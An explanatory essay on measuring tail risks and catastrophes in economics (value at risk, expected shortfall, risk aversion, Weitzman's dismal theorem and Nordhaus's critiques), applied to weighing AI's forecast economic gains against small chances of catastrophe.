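# Tail risk and catastrophic outcomes in the economic assessment of AI

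## What is a tail risk, and how do economists measure it?

A tail risk is the chance of a rare and extreme outcome, usually a very large loss. The name comes from the graph of a probability distribution, which is high in the middle, where the common outcomes lie, and thins out into "tails" at the ends. Investors, insurers and climate economists developed most of the tools for handling such risks, and economists who study artificial intelligence now use them.

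Economic assessments of AI usually start from its average effect on productivity. That average can be a poor guide to a technology that brings steady gains in nearly every year but, rarely, a loss big enough to wipe them out. Part of the worry about such losses concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions with delegated authority, such as trading, making payments or changing software. For example, an agent can buy a share itself instead of recommending it to a user, as a chatbot would.

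Rare events can be familiar ones. The economist Quiggin (2018) points out in *why extremely unlikely climate events matter* that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "extremely unlikely" for probabilities of 0 to 5 percent. Most things people insure against, such as a car crash or an early death in any given year, fall in that range.

### Distributions and their tails

A probability distribution assigns a probability to each possible outcome. Suppose a system has 100 equally likely outcomes for a year. It gains $2 million in 98 of them, loses $20 million in one, and loses $200 million in another.

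The median, the middle outcome when the years are ranked from worst to best, is a gain of $2 million. The mean, the sum of all outcomes divided by their number, is (98 × 2 − 20 − 200) / 100 = −0.24, or a loss of $0.24 million. So the system loses money on average even though the typical year is profitable. The two bad years form the left tail, the part of the distribution that holds the rare, very bad outcomes. Without the worst year, the mean would be a gain of about $1.8 million.

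A track record is little help in judging this risk. If each year's outcome is independent, the chance of 20 good years in a row is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 67 percent. Most owners looking back over 20 years would therefore see $40 million of profit and no loss.

The size of a tail risk depends heavily on how fast probabilities shrink towards the end of the tail. Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years* compares earthquakes with human height. The earthquake that struck Japan in March 2011 was six times larger than the most powerful one previously measured there. If earthquakes followed the same kind of distribution as height, that would be like meeting a 20-foot-tall woman.

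Height roughly follows the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, which has thin tails. The chance of landing more than three standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) below the mean is about 1 in 740. At six standard deviations it is about 1 in a billion, so doubling the distance makes the event more than a million times rarer. The Pareto distribution, a power law, behaves very differently. Its formula for losses above some minimum size m is:

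P(loss > x) = (m / x)^a

The exponent a determines how fat the tail is. When a = 2, each doubling of the loss cuts its probability to a quarter, no matter how large the loss already is. When a is 1 or less, the probability of larger losses falls so slowly that the mean loss is infinite.

The Harvard economist Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, calls a tail fat when its probability approaches zero more slowly than exponentially. His standard example is the Pareto distribution, and the normal distribution's tails are not fat by this definition. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, notes that the term "fat tail" has no generally accepted definition. He cites a scheme in which the normal distribution is "medium-tailed" and only distributions with a hard limit on how bad outcomes can get are "thin".

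Limited data can also make the tails of a forecast fatter. If an outcome is normally distributed but analysts have to estimate its variance from a limited number of observations, their forecast follows a t-distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution. Weitzman's dismal theorem, under which the expected loss can be infinite, builds on this kind of uncertainty. Nordhaus uses the term tail dominance for cases where the choice of policy depends strongly on the most extreme outcomes. The dominance is weak if that choice converges as analysts include ever rarer events, and strong if it doesn't.

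### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Banks wanted a single number for the left tail, and for many years they used value at risk, the loss that a portfolio does not exceed with a stated probability. In *Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2001) restate it as the minimum loss in the worst 1 percent of cases. They find it strange that financial risk managers most often ask about this minimum. They think it more natural to ask about the average loss in those cases, which is called the expected shortfall.

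In the 100-year example, the loss is at most $20 million in 99 of the 100 years, so the 99 percent value at risk is $20 million. The worst 1 percent of cases is a single year with a loss of $200 million, so the 99 percent expected shortfall is $200 million. The table also shows a second version in which the worst year's loss is ten times as large.

| Measure | Worst year loses $200 million | Worst year loses $2 billion |
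|---|---|---|
| Median | gain of $2 million | gain of $2 million |
| Mean | loss of $0.24 million | loss of $18.24 million |
| 99 percent value at risk | $20 million | $20 million |
| 99 percent expected shortfall | $200 million | $2 billion |

Value at risk does not change, because it marks only the threshold of the tail. At the 95 percent level it looks even more reassuring, because the threshold is the system's usual gain of $2 million rather than a loss, even though the average of the worst five years is a loss of $42.8 million.

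Acerbi and Tasche's main objection to value at risk is that it can give a combined portfolio more risk than the sum of its parts, which they argue a sensible measure should never do. Suppose a bank holds two loans of $100 million, each with a 0.8 percent chance of total loss, and the loans never fail together. Each loan has a 99 percent value at risk of zero, since its chance of loss is below 1 percent. Together they have a 1.6 percent chance of losing $100 million, so the value at risk of the pair is $100 million. A supervisor who added up the separate figures would require the bank to hold no capital against the loans. Expected shortfall is $80 million for each loan and $100 million for the pair, which is less than the $160 million sum.

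Expected shortfall is the better measure, but it requires more data. In the 100-year example, it depends entirely on one year, which most records would not contain. If the losses have a Pareto tail with an exponent of 1 or less, expected shortfall has no finite value.

### Utility, risk aversion and the price of a life

A loss of $200 million is ruin for one owner and a rounding error for a large state. Economists deal with this through a utility function, which assigns a level of well-being to each level of consumption c. The most common choice has constant relative risk aversion:

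u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or u(c) = ln c when γ = 1

The number γ, which some authors write as η or α, is the degree of risk aversion. It determines how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much if γ = 1 and a quarter as much if γ = 2.

Economists can use such a function to compute a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed level of consumption that a person values as much as a given gamble. The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, a guide to appraising public projects, gives an example in which households consume 100 in a normal year and 10 in a year with a flood. The chance of a flood is 20 percent, so their expected consumption is 82. With γ at 1.2, their certainty equivalent is 57.5. They would therefore give up 42.5 to eliminate the flood risk, although the expected damage is only 18.

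The same formula, in which γ appears in an exponent, gives a certainty equivalent of about 36 when γ is 2 and about 22 when it is 3. The OECD chapter reports a wide range of estimates for γ: around 1 from experiments, about 1.5 from Groom and Maddison's work on British insurance markets, and above 10 for some private decisions.

Many analysts approximate the risk premium, the gap between expected consumption and the certainty equivalent, by multiplying γ by the variance of consumption and dividing by twice its mean. This works well for small risks, but it gives 9.5 for the flood, when the true premium is 24.5. Anyone who relies on variance alone will therefore undervalue protection against large losses.

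When γ is 1 or more, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so no finite sum is too much to pay to avoid even a tiny chance of zero consumption. Economists who want a finite price for deadly risks often use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount that people or governments will pay for small cuts in the risk of death, expressed per death avoided. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life in that group is $10 million. This value applies to small risks and doesn't imply that anyone in the group would accept certain death for $10 million. Weitzman extends the idea to the extinction of civilization and says only that the resulting number is "presumably very big".

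### Four sizes of catastrophe

Weitzman adopts the legal scholar Richard Posner's definition of a catastrophe as an event "believed to have a very low probability of materializing" whose harm would be "so great and sudden as to seem discontinuous with the flow of events" before it. Posner (2008) also allows for disasters whose probability is unknown. His discussion of the 2005 flooding of New Orleans shows how a small annual risk adds up over time. Engineers had put the risk at 0.33 percent a year, which comes to almost 10 percent over thirty years. The flood killed about 1/250 as many people as the tsunami he compares it with, yet the losses were enormous.

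Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, describe catastrophe risk more abstractly, as a spread in the distribution of losses. One certain death a year and a 1 percent annual chance of 100 deaths have the same expected toll, but only the second has a spread, from no deaths to 100.

These definitions cover events of very different sizes, and for AI it helps to distinguish four kinds. The smallest is the **failure of a firm**, when its losses exceed its capital. Owners, lenders and staff suffer, and competitors take over the customers. Expected shortfall is a reasonable measure of this risk.

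In a **financial crisis**, many institutions fail or stop lending at about the same time. Nordhaus counts the 23 percent fall in stock prices on October 19, 1987 and the financial collapse of 2007–08 among the momentous tail events of history. The danger is systemic risk, the risk that losses spread until a whole market or network stops working. Adding up each firm's own risk figures misses this risk, because each firm assumes the others will survive.

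An **economic collapse** is a deep fall in the consumption of a whole population. The certainty equivalent suits this case, and its value depends heavily on the choice of γ. Survivors can rebuild, so the size of the loss also depends on how long rebuilding takes.

**Extinction** is permanent because nobody is left to rebuild. Economists can't express it as a level of consumption, so they need something like the value of a statistical life to compare it with economic gains. Existential risk is a slightly wider term that also covers equally permanent losses that leave some people alive.

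### When a government can ignore risk

There is a respectable argument that governments don't need most of this for small projects. In 1970, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind concluded that when the public bears the risks of a public investment, "the government should ignore uncertainty in evaluating public investments" and look only at the mean, because it spreads each risk among a great many people. *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy* (Gardner, 1979) quotes the passage.

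If 50 million taxpayers share the system from the 100-year example, its worst year costs each of them $4. If each consumes $50,000 a year and has a γ of 2, the shortcut for small risks, which is accurate here, gives an annual cost of bearing the risk of about $160 for all 50 million together. Doubling the number of taxpayers would halve that total, because each share would halve and its variance would fall to a quarter. The expected loss of $240,000 a year stays the same however many taxpayers share it, and is still a reason to reject the system.

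*A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem* (Foldes and Rees, 1977) lists the theorem's conditions. The government must first take all the benefits and pay all the costs, then pass on the net result through taxes. The returns must be statistically independent of what each person would have earned without the project. Each person's share of the returns must shrink towards zero as the population grows.

A shared catastrophe violates the condition of independence, because its losses arrive when everyone's other income is falling. It also violates the condition that each person's share of the loss be small, because a collapse that destroys a fifth of national consumption cuts the average person's consumption by a fifth, whether the country has five million inhabitants or five hundred million. Economists call a weakness shared by many firms or machines a common exposure, and diversification cannot remove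 it. AI agents that run on the same underlying model could fail together because they share its weaknesses.

Gollier (2025) points out in *The Welfare Cost of Ignoring the Beta* that Arrow and Lind stated the independence condition themselves, but most governments still use one discount rate (the rate at which they mark down future benefits) for both safe and risky projects. Gollier estimates that the welfare loss from this mistake is equivalent to a permanent 15 to 45 percent cut in consumption. The estimate comes from a calibrated model that includes rare disasters, and the top of the range requires an extra assumption about how governments ration funds, so it is better evidence that the condition matters than of how much it matters.

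Dependence can also count in a project's favour. The OECD chapter gives the example of a farmer who earns £5,000 in a normal year and £4,000 in a flood year, with a 20 percent chance of a flood. Flood defences would bring in a net £350 in a flood year and cost £100 in a normal year, an average loss of £10 a year. If the farmer's γ is about 0.9 or higher, the defences are still worth building because they pay out when income is low.

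## When do rare large losses outweigh average gains?

Suppose that a new technology raises everyone's consumption by 3 percent with a probability of 99 percent, and cuts it by 90 percent with a probability of 1 percent. If today's consumption is 1, the average outcome is 0.99 × 1.03 + 0.01 × 0.10 = 1.0207, a rise of 2.1 percent. An assessment based on averages would approve the technology. The certainty equivalent depends on γ:

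- With γ = 1, utility is ln c. Its expected value is 0.99 × ln 1.03 + 0.01 × ln 0.10 = 0.0293 − 0.0230, or about 0.006. The certainty equivalent is e^0.006, a rise of 0.6 percent.
- With γ = 2, utility is −1/c. The expected value of 1/c is 0.99/1.03 + 0.01/0.10 = 0.961 + 0.100 = 1.061. The certainty equivalent is 1/1.061 = 0.942, a fall of 5.8 percent.
- With γ = 3, utility is −1/(2c²). The expected value of 1/c² is 0.99/1.03² + 0.01/0.10² = 0.933 + 1.000 = 1.933. The certainty equivalent is 1/√1.933 = 0.719, a fall of 28 percent.

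In the last case, the one bad outcome counts for more than the other 99 percent of the distribution. A γ of 3 is not unusual. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) gives a range of 1.5 to 4, based on the macroeconomics and finance literatures.

The same arithmetic gives the probability at which a loss cancels the 3 percent gain. If the loss is more likely than that, people are better off without the technology.

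| Size of the fall | Judged by average consumption | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 1 in 11 | 1 in 13 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 19 |
| 90 percent | 1 in 31 | 1 in 79 | 1 in 310 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 99 percent | 1 in 34 | 1 in 157 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 174,000 |

The average is a tolerable guide to a fall of 30 percent, which is a very severe depression, and the choice of γ changes little. For a fall of 99 percent, using a γ of 3 instead of the average changes the result by a factor of about 5,000.

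If relative risk aversion (γ) is 1, a 4.8 percent gain in consumption is enough to offset a 1 percent chance of a 99 percent fall, but if γ is 2, no gain is enough. When γ is 2 and today's consumption is set to 1, the bad outcome alone adds 0.01/0.01 = 1 to the expected value of 1/c, where c is consumption. The certainty equivalent therefore stays below today's consumption however rich people become in the other 99 percent of cases. Much in Charles Jones's growth models of AI depends on the value of γ.

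The gamble assumes that the gain and the loss last equally long. If the gain is permanent and the economy recovers from the collapse within a decade, the bet is better than it appears in the table. From here on, a catastrophe means an economic collapse, or extinction if consumption falls below what people need to survive.

### Why limited data leave a fat tail

Weitzman's dismal theorem concerns a society that has to estimate probabilities and worst cases from limited experience, whereas in the gamble both were given.

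In its simplest version, the logarithm of future consumption, y = ln c, follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. Marginal utility, the value of one more unit of consumption, is c^(−γ), which equals e^(−γy). Its expected value is Weitzman's main measure of what the uncertainty costs. Apart from impatience, it is the amount of consumption people would give up today for one guaranteed extra unit in the future. If they know s, then

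E[c^(−γ)] = exp(γ²s²/2)

This is finite for every s but rises very quickly. With γ = 2, it is 1.02 at s = 0.1, 7.4 at s = 1, and about 66 million at s = 3.

Now suppose that people don't know s and must infer it from n past observations. Large values of s become less plausible as observations accumulate, because a widely spread distribution would rarely produce results so close together. But for large s, the plausibility falls only as a power of s, s^(−n). Weitzman adds a prior (the belief held before seeing the data) that is also a power of s, since any other form would make the answer depend on the units of measurement. The total weight on large s then falls as s^(−N), where N reflects both the data and the prior.

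When N = 20, doubling s from 3 to 6 reduces the weight by a factor of about a million but raises expected marginal utility by a factor of e^54, a 24-digit number. The increase also outweighs the reduction at every further doubling, so expected marginal utility averaged over all possible values of s is infinite. More data raise N, but the average remains infinite because exponential growth eventually exceeds any power of s.

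Weitzman's proof covers many distributions besides the normal, including some with a lower limit for any given s. It requires only that relative risk aversion stay above some positive number at all levels of consumption.

The infinity comes from extremely low levels of consumption. If past variation has been small, N = 20 and γ = 2, the product of probability and marginal utility starts to rise only when consumption has fallen to about 1/20,000 of today's level, which nobody would survive. With N = 5, the rise starts at about 8 percent of today's level, which some people might survive. So the amount of relevant experience matters a good deal in practice, even though the theorem holds for any finite amount.

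### A price for the end of civilization

Weitzman doesn't recommend spending everything on safety. He makes the model finite by assuming a minimum consumption D, below which people die, and setting the utility of death at zero. Above D, utility is

U(c) = (c^(1−γ) − D^(1−γ)) / (1−γ)

He then derives D from something that economists can at least try to estimate. Let λ be the extra consumption a person requires per unit of added risk of death. This is the value of a statistical life, measured in years of consumption. For someone who consumes 1, a small risk q is acceptable if the extra consumption λq, which is worth λq in utility, makes up for the expected loss q × U(1). So λ = U(1), and rearranging gives

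D = [1 + (γ−1)λ]^(−1/(γ−1))

Weitzman takes λ to be about 100 for an individual life. With γ = 2, D is then about 1 percent of today's consumption. He thinks λ must be much higher for the loss of civilization or of life on earth, and he tries 1,000. Under the dismal theorem, expected marginal utility grows without limit as λ does.

One of his examples is a 0.5 percent chance of a life-ending catastrophe, with λ at 1,000 and γ at 2. Society would give up 83 percent of its consumption to remove the risk. For γ = 2 the share w follows from a short formula:

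w = qλ / (1 + qλ)

Here qλ is 0.005 × 1,000 = 5, so the share is 5/6, or 83 percent. The share is 33 percent if λ is 100 and 98 percent if λ is 10,000, and nobody knows which of these values of λ is right for a civilization.

The formula depends on the probability of the catastrophe, q, and the size of the loss, but not directly on how fat the tail is. A fat tail matters here because it makes q larger or harder to estimate.

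### Nordhaus's simpler version

Nordhaus reduces the theorem to a comparison of exponents. Suppose that, for consumption c close to zero, the probability density behaves like c^k. A low k means a fat tail. Utility behaves like c^(1−γ), with γ above 1, so probability times utility behaves like c^(k+1−γ). The integral of this from zero up to some small level b is proportional to

b^(k+2−γ) / (k+2−γ)

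provided that k + 2 − γ is positive. If it is zero or negative, the integral is infinite. Marginal utility behaves like c^(−γ), which is one power lower, so expected marginal utility is finite only if k + 1 − γ is positive.

With γ = 2.5 and k = 2, the two conditions give 1.5 and 0.5, so both expected values are finite. With γ = 3.5 and k = 1, they give −0.5 and −1.5, so both are infinite. A fat tail therefore makes the expected values infinite only if it is fat enough relative to γ.

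The next table shows how expected marginal utility changes as an analyst includes progressively worse outcomes. The calculations use a density proportional to c^k for c from 0 to 1 and leave out the constant.

| Worst outcome included | γ = 2.5, k = 2 | γ = 3.5, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent of today's consumption | 1.37 | 20 |
| 1 percent | 1.80 | 666 |
| 0.01 percent | 1.98 | 666,666 |
| no limit | 2 | infinite |

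The first column converges, although outcomes below a tenth of today's consumption still account for about a third of the total. Nordhaus calls this weak tail dominance. The second column never converges, which he calls strong tail dominance. His third class is tail irrelevance, where the extremes make little or no difference to the outcome or the policy.

He illustrates the classes with a building code for an earthquake zone. Planners first consider only earthquakes with at least a 1 percent chance per year and decide to forbid building within 100 meters of the fault. They then repeat the analysis with cutoffs of 0.1 percent, 0.01 percent and so on. In many cases the rule barely changes, because the rarer earthquakes are worse but not bad enough to justify a different rule. Under strong tail dominance, the distance would keep growing, to 200 meters, then 400, then 1,000, and no best rule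 would exist.

### The argument over infinite losses

In the first round of the dispute, Nordhaus agreed in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that Weitzman had an important point about the choice of probability distributions, but found the theorem's conditions too limited to cover a wide range of uncertain situations. Nordhaus repeated the objections in the 2010 paper.

Nordhaus first criticizes the assumption that zero consumption is infinitely bad. It implies that society should pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the probability of impact were 10^(−1,000,000). Societies tolerate tiny risks of disaster when removing them would be ruinously expensive, so he would treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

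In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) agrees that nobody would pay an infinite amount. But he argues that limiting the loss removes the infinity without solving the problem, because the result then depends on exactly where the analyst sets the limit. The jump from 33 to 98 percent in the example above supports his argument.

Weitzman also points to the formulas that convert warming into economic damage. Nordhaus's climate model divides consumption by one plus a multiple of the squared temperature rise. Weitzman prefers to divide it by an exponential of the same square, and shows that no one can tell the two formulas apart at low temperatures. If both give a loss of 2.5 percent at 2.5°C, then Nordhaus's gives losses of 62 percent at 20°C and 79 percent at 30°C, while Weitzman's gives 80 and 97 percent. At γ = 2, the difference at 30°C makes marginal utility more than fifty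 times higher under Weitzman's formula than under Nordhaus's.

Pindyck accepts that tails can be fat but rejects the conclusion Weitzman draws from this. He compares a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed distribution for future warming. Warming of at least 4.5°C has a probability of about 10 percent under both, but warming of 10°C or more has a probability of 4.1 percent under the fat-tailed distribution and 0.67 percent under the thin-tailed one. In his deliberately simple model, consumption is 1/(1 + T), where T is the warming in degrees. With γ = 2 and no limit on marginal utility, expected marginal utility is 13 for the thin tail and infinite for the fat one.

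Pindyck then assumes that marginal utility stops rising at some level of warming. If it stops at 5°C, where consumption has fallen by 83 percent, his formulas give 10.4 for the thin tail and 7.9 for the fat one. The thin-tailed distribution then makes the stronger case for strict policy, because it puts more probability on warming of 2 to 4°C, which is already very costly in this model. If marginal utility stops rising only at 15°C, where consumption has fallen by 94 percent, the fat tail gives the higher value, 17 against 13.

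This seems to me the most useful correction to the dismal theorem, if one reads it as a guide to where to look.

 An analyst who asks only whether the tail is fat can get the direction of policy wrong.

Nordhaus's second objection is that the theorem does not evaluate any policy. It shows that an expected loss can be infinite, but cost-benefit analysis requires estimating how much a particular action would change that loss. If asteroids could cause unlimited harm but no available policy could stop the worst of them, those worst cases would be irrelevant to the decision. The same objection applies to technology, because a country that gives up a dangerous technology while others keep it loses the benefits and may still suffer the catastrophe.

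Weitzman compares the burden of proof to a decision about fire insurance. One expert tells a homeowner that insurance is unnecessary because so few such houses burn down, and another recommends full cover. If both seem equally credible, the homeowner shouldn't toss a coin, because the two possible mistakes have such different costs. The same reasoning applies to the opening gamble. Suppose one expert puts the chance of the 90 percent fall at 1 percent, another puts it at zero, and an analyst trusts them equally. The analyst should use 0.5 percent, or 1 in 200, which still exceeds the limit of 1 in 310 for γ = 2.

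This argument's weakness is that anyone can claim a fat tail. Nordhaus had warned that people who accepted the theorem would be overwhelmed by anxiety about endless possible disasters. Weitzman replies that he counts only about half a dozen serious candidates, and that each may deserve its own rough estimate. That is a fair answer, but it means the theorem cannot replace an estimate of how likely each disaster is.

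### How fat is the tail of past disasters?

Nordhaus's third objection, which came after Weitzman's reply, is empirical. If economic disasters have happened often enough, their sizes should show how fat the tail is. The first of his two data sets comes from Emi Nakamura, Jón Steinsson, Robert Barro and José Ursúa, who studied 24 relatively developed countries over about a century. They estimate that a country has a 1.7 percent chance per year of entering a disaster. Disasters last 6.5 years on average, and consumption falls by about 30 percent from peak to trough.

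The second set covers 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Nordhaus looked at output per person over ten-year periods and found that it fell by at least 15 percent in 11 percent of them and by more than 50 percent in 1.1 percent. He describes the 11 percent as almost ten times the frequency in the first set and attributes the difference to the inclusion of poor countries. But the first set's 1.7 percent is the rate at which countries enter disasters each year. A country that enters disasters at that rate and stays in each for 6.5 years spends about 10 percent of its time in one, so the two sets may be closer than he suggests.

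Wars and turmoil in commodity prices account for many of the largest economic falls. Of 25 of the period's largest natural disasters, only one coincided with a top economic disaster. It happened in Iran, and Nordhaus thinks revolution was the more likely cause of the economic disaster there.

He then fits a Pareto distribution to the falls. The exponent is 4.2 for the whole disaster sample, 3.9 for the 50 largest falls in the first data set, and about 2.3 to 2.4 for the most extreme falls in the second. Using 3 as a representative exponent, he concludes that expected marginal utility would be infinite only if γ were at least 4, which he considers higher than normally observed.

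This step mistakenly treats two exponents as the same. Nordhaus estimates the exponent a of the cumulative probability, meaning that the chance of consumption falling below a level c behaves like c^a. The k in his condition is the exponent of the density, which is the derivative of that probability and behaves like c^(a−1). So k equals a − 1, and the condition k + 1 − γ > 0 becomes a > γ. With an exponent of 3, expected marginal utility is infinite once γ reaches 3, and with his fattest-tailed estimates, once γ reaches about 2.3. Both values are well inside the range that Pindyck reports.

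The historical evidence is therefore less reassuring than Nordhaus suggests, but it doesn't show that Weitzman is right either. The estimate of 2.36 for falls above 70 percent has a standard error of 0.75, which Nordhaus notes is too small because his periods overlap. The most extreme points in his plot all come from one country, Liberia. The infinity depends on what happens between a fall of 90 percent and a fall of 100 percent, where the data provide almost no guidance. Countries in the sample could also trade with others or receive aid, which would be impossible if the whole world collapsed.

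### What carries over from climate to other technologies

The algebra applies to any risk, not just rising temperatures, that could take a whole society's consumption close to zero. Weitzman limits it to such risks because losses that touch only a small part of society's wealth have a natural ceiling, which makes the fatness of the tail matter much less. The failure of a company that uses AI agents normally has such a ceiling, but a loss that spreads through the whole economy may not.

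Long before the current AI systems, Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" among his half dozen possible disasters, and Nordhaus mentioned "robotic enslavement". Neither gave a probability for these outcomes, and Weitzman said that climate change worried him much more than the other disasters on his list.

His reasons for ranking the risks are more useful here than the ranking itself. Astronomers know a lot about asteroid orbits and past collisions, so the probability of a collision is almost known. There is little direct experience with genetically modified crops, but countless mutations have already gone through natural selection, which gives some reason to doubt that an artificial gene would take over in the wild. He argues that climate change offers neither relevant experience nor a similar reason for reassurance, because the speed and size of the increase in greenhouse gases are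 unprecedented. A new technology can be assessed in the same way, by asking how much relevant experience exists and whether some known mechanism limits the damage.

Economists assessing AI can't borrow their probabilities or upper limits for extreme outcomes from climate research. Weitzman roughly estimated a 5 percent chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1 percent chance above 20°C, based on 22 published studies and an allowance for further greenhouse gas releases from thawing soils. Nordhaus used a 400,000-year Antarctic ice core record to argue that a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet by no more than about 12°C. There is no comparable record for a technology as new as AI.

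Weitzman and Nordhaus's dispute about how to combine climate studies applies to pooling expert opinions on AI. Weitzman averaged the studies' estimates of the temperature that warming has a 5 percent chance of exceeding. Nordhaus objected that this overstates the tail if the studies are independent. A study with ten observations has a much wider margin of error than one with ten thousand, and averaging the two margins discards most of the larger study's information. Weitzman replied that most of the studies used different models and methods, so they were closer to rival theories than to repeated samples. If AI experts disagree because they hold different theories, averaging their probabilities keeps the tail, while treating their estimates as noisy measurements of one true value shrinks it.

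Weitzman's warning about simulations also applies generally. Analysts often estimate risks by running a model many times with randomly chosen inputs. If a catastrophe has a probability of 1 in 100,000, a simulation with 1,000 runs will miss it 99 percent of the time, and the result will look as if the risk didn't exist. Weitzman recommends sampling the worst cases, including losses of 99 percent or more, far more heavily than their probability warrants, then weighting the results to correct for this.

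The case against delay is more specific to climate. About 35 percent of an added unit of carbon dioxide is still in the air after 100 years and about 20 percent after 1,000, so a society that discovers its mistake late can do little about it. People can withdraw some technologies much faster, but only if they notice the danger in time.

Finally, the dismal theorem does not account for gains. Climate policy gives up some consumption to reduce a risk, whereas with a new technology the same decision brings both the gain and the risk. A full assessment therefore has to include both, as in the opening gamble.

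### Several catastrophes at once

Possible catastrophes cannot be assessed one at a time, and Pindyck gives a simple reason. Suppose there are twelve, and society would pay 10 percent of GDP to avoid each one if it were the only threat. Avoiding all twelve at that price would cost 120 percent of GDP.

In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) work out what society should do when it faces more than one catastrophe. In their introductory example, two catastrophes will happen at a future date unless society prevents them. Each would halve consumption at that date, so together they would leave a quarter. Preventing one costs a fixed share of consumption, both today and at the future date. Consumption today is 1, the coefficient of relative risk aversion (γ) is 2, and there is no discounting, so welfare is the sum of −1/c over the two dates, where c is consumption.

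If only one of the catastrophes existed, society would give up as much as 33 percent of its consumption to prevent it. When both exist, it would give up as much as 40 percent to prevent one of them, because the other makes people poorer at the future date and they value what remains more highly. This effect requires a γ above 1. To prevent both, society would give up only 60 percent, which is less than twice 40, because each sacrifice makes the next one more painful.

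Now let the price of preventing each catastrophe be 35 percent. Each one passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, since 40 is more than 35. The three possible policies compare as follows:

- Preventing neither gives welfare of −(1 + 4) = −5.
- Preventing one leaves 65 percent of consumption today and half of that later. Welfare is −(1 + 2)/0.65 = −4.62.
- Preventing both leaves 0.65 × 0.65, or 42 percent, at both dates. Welfare is −2/0.4225 = −4.73.

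The best policy is to prevent one catastrophe and accept the other. Once society has paid to prevent the first, preventing the second is worth only 33 percent of what remains but still costs 35 percent.

Starting with the worst catastrophe and working down the list can also fail. Martin and Pindyck describe a case with three catastrophes in which preventing the first offers by far the largest benefit relative to its cost. If society could prevent only one, it should choose the first. Preventing all three would be better still, but the best policy is to prevent only the second and third.

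These effects disappear when the projects are few and small relative to the economy. A flood barrier for one valley can be assessed with its own cost-benefit analysis, but a program that takes several percent of world consumption can't, and neither can each program in a large group of small ones.

The value of reducing AI's risks depends on what society is also doing about pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The catastrophes may also be connected. Martin and Pindyck give the example of a policy against nuclear terrorism that also makes bioterrorism less likely, and their method can count both benefits. It can also include what they call bonanzas, such as research that makes a large rise in consumption more likely. Such an assessment would count all three effects of a technology that could cause one catastrophe, help prevent another, and raise consumption in most cases.

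## How large are AI's forecast gains, and how likely do experts think a catastrophe is?

Whether a small chance of disaster outweighs AI's benefits depends on how large each is. Economists have published many estimates of the benefits. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate the chance of one, so most probabilities come from asking AI researchers and experienced forecasters.

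### How much growth?

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise American productivity by 0.71 percent over ten years. In scenarios by Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, growth reaches 18 percent a year. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the difference at 25-fold, but it divides Korinek's annual figure by Acemoglu's ten-year total. Acemoglu's estimate comes to about 0.07 percentage points a year, so the gap is closer to 250-fold.

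Acemoglu divides work into easy and hard tasks. Easy tasks, such as transcribing a recording, have a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and result. Hard tasks, such as diagnosing a cough or teaching a class, depend on context, and their results may take a long time to judge. He expects AI to affect only about 5 percent of output. A total gain of 0.71 percent then implies that costs in that 5 percent fall by about 14 percent, since 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.007. If the same saving applied to half of all output, the gain would be 7 percent.

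Korinek thinks that tasks lie on a continuum of difficulty and that AI systems will keep progressing to harder ones. Forecasters also disagree about how quickly the economy can put AI's capabilities to use. OECD economists expect AI to add about half a percentage point to annual productivity growth, because licensing, liability and regulation slow its adoption in sectors such as health care. Goldman Sachs expects 1.5 percentage points, because it thinks investors will pay to remove such obstacles wherever the returns are good.

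Forecasts differ most depending on whether they assume AI can do research. If AI only helps produce goods and services, the economy becomes richer once and growth then returns to its old rate. If AI can also produce ideas, the number of researchers depends on computing power instead of population. Growth could then keep accelerating, as long as the number of researchers grows faster than new ideas become harder to find.

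Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, work with a much narrower range. They start from Congressional Budget Office projections, which already include 0.1 percentage points of growth a year from AI over the coming decade. In three of their four scenarios, AI adds another 0.5 points a year to business-sector productivity growth. With the extra investment this attracts, GDP is about 5 percent higher after ten years, 10 percent after twenty and 16 percent after thirty. In the fourth scenario, AI adds a full point a year but permanently removes 6 percent of workers from employment. They do not assign probabilities to the scenarios, a task they consider "exceedingly difficult".

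The most relevant model for AI agents, in RAND researcher Tobias Sytsma's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), compares an economy that limits AI to tools with one in which AI agents can replace human workers and researchers and copy themselves. Sytsma simulates the years 2025 to 2045 many times with different inputs. The agent economy grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average, and 2.6 points faster in the median simulation. In about 2 percent of simulations the tool economy grows faster, because the agents are inefficient and short of computing power.

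By 2045 the agent economy is on average between three and nearly four times as large as the tool economy. The typical result is much smaller, since 2.6 extra percentage points of growth a year for twenty years make an economy only about 1.7 times as large. The average is higher because the agent economy becomes larger by several orders of magnitude in a few simulations, so rare outcomes dominate the mean here too, although these outcomes are gains.

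Sytsma's model excludes rare disasters because he assumes that developers have solved safety and alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He presents his results as an upper bound on the economic gains. The model is a reasonable way to estimate what AI agents could be worth if they work, but it can't be used to judge whether they are worth the risk.

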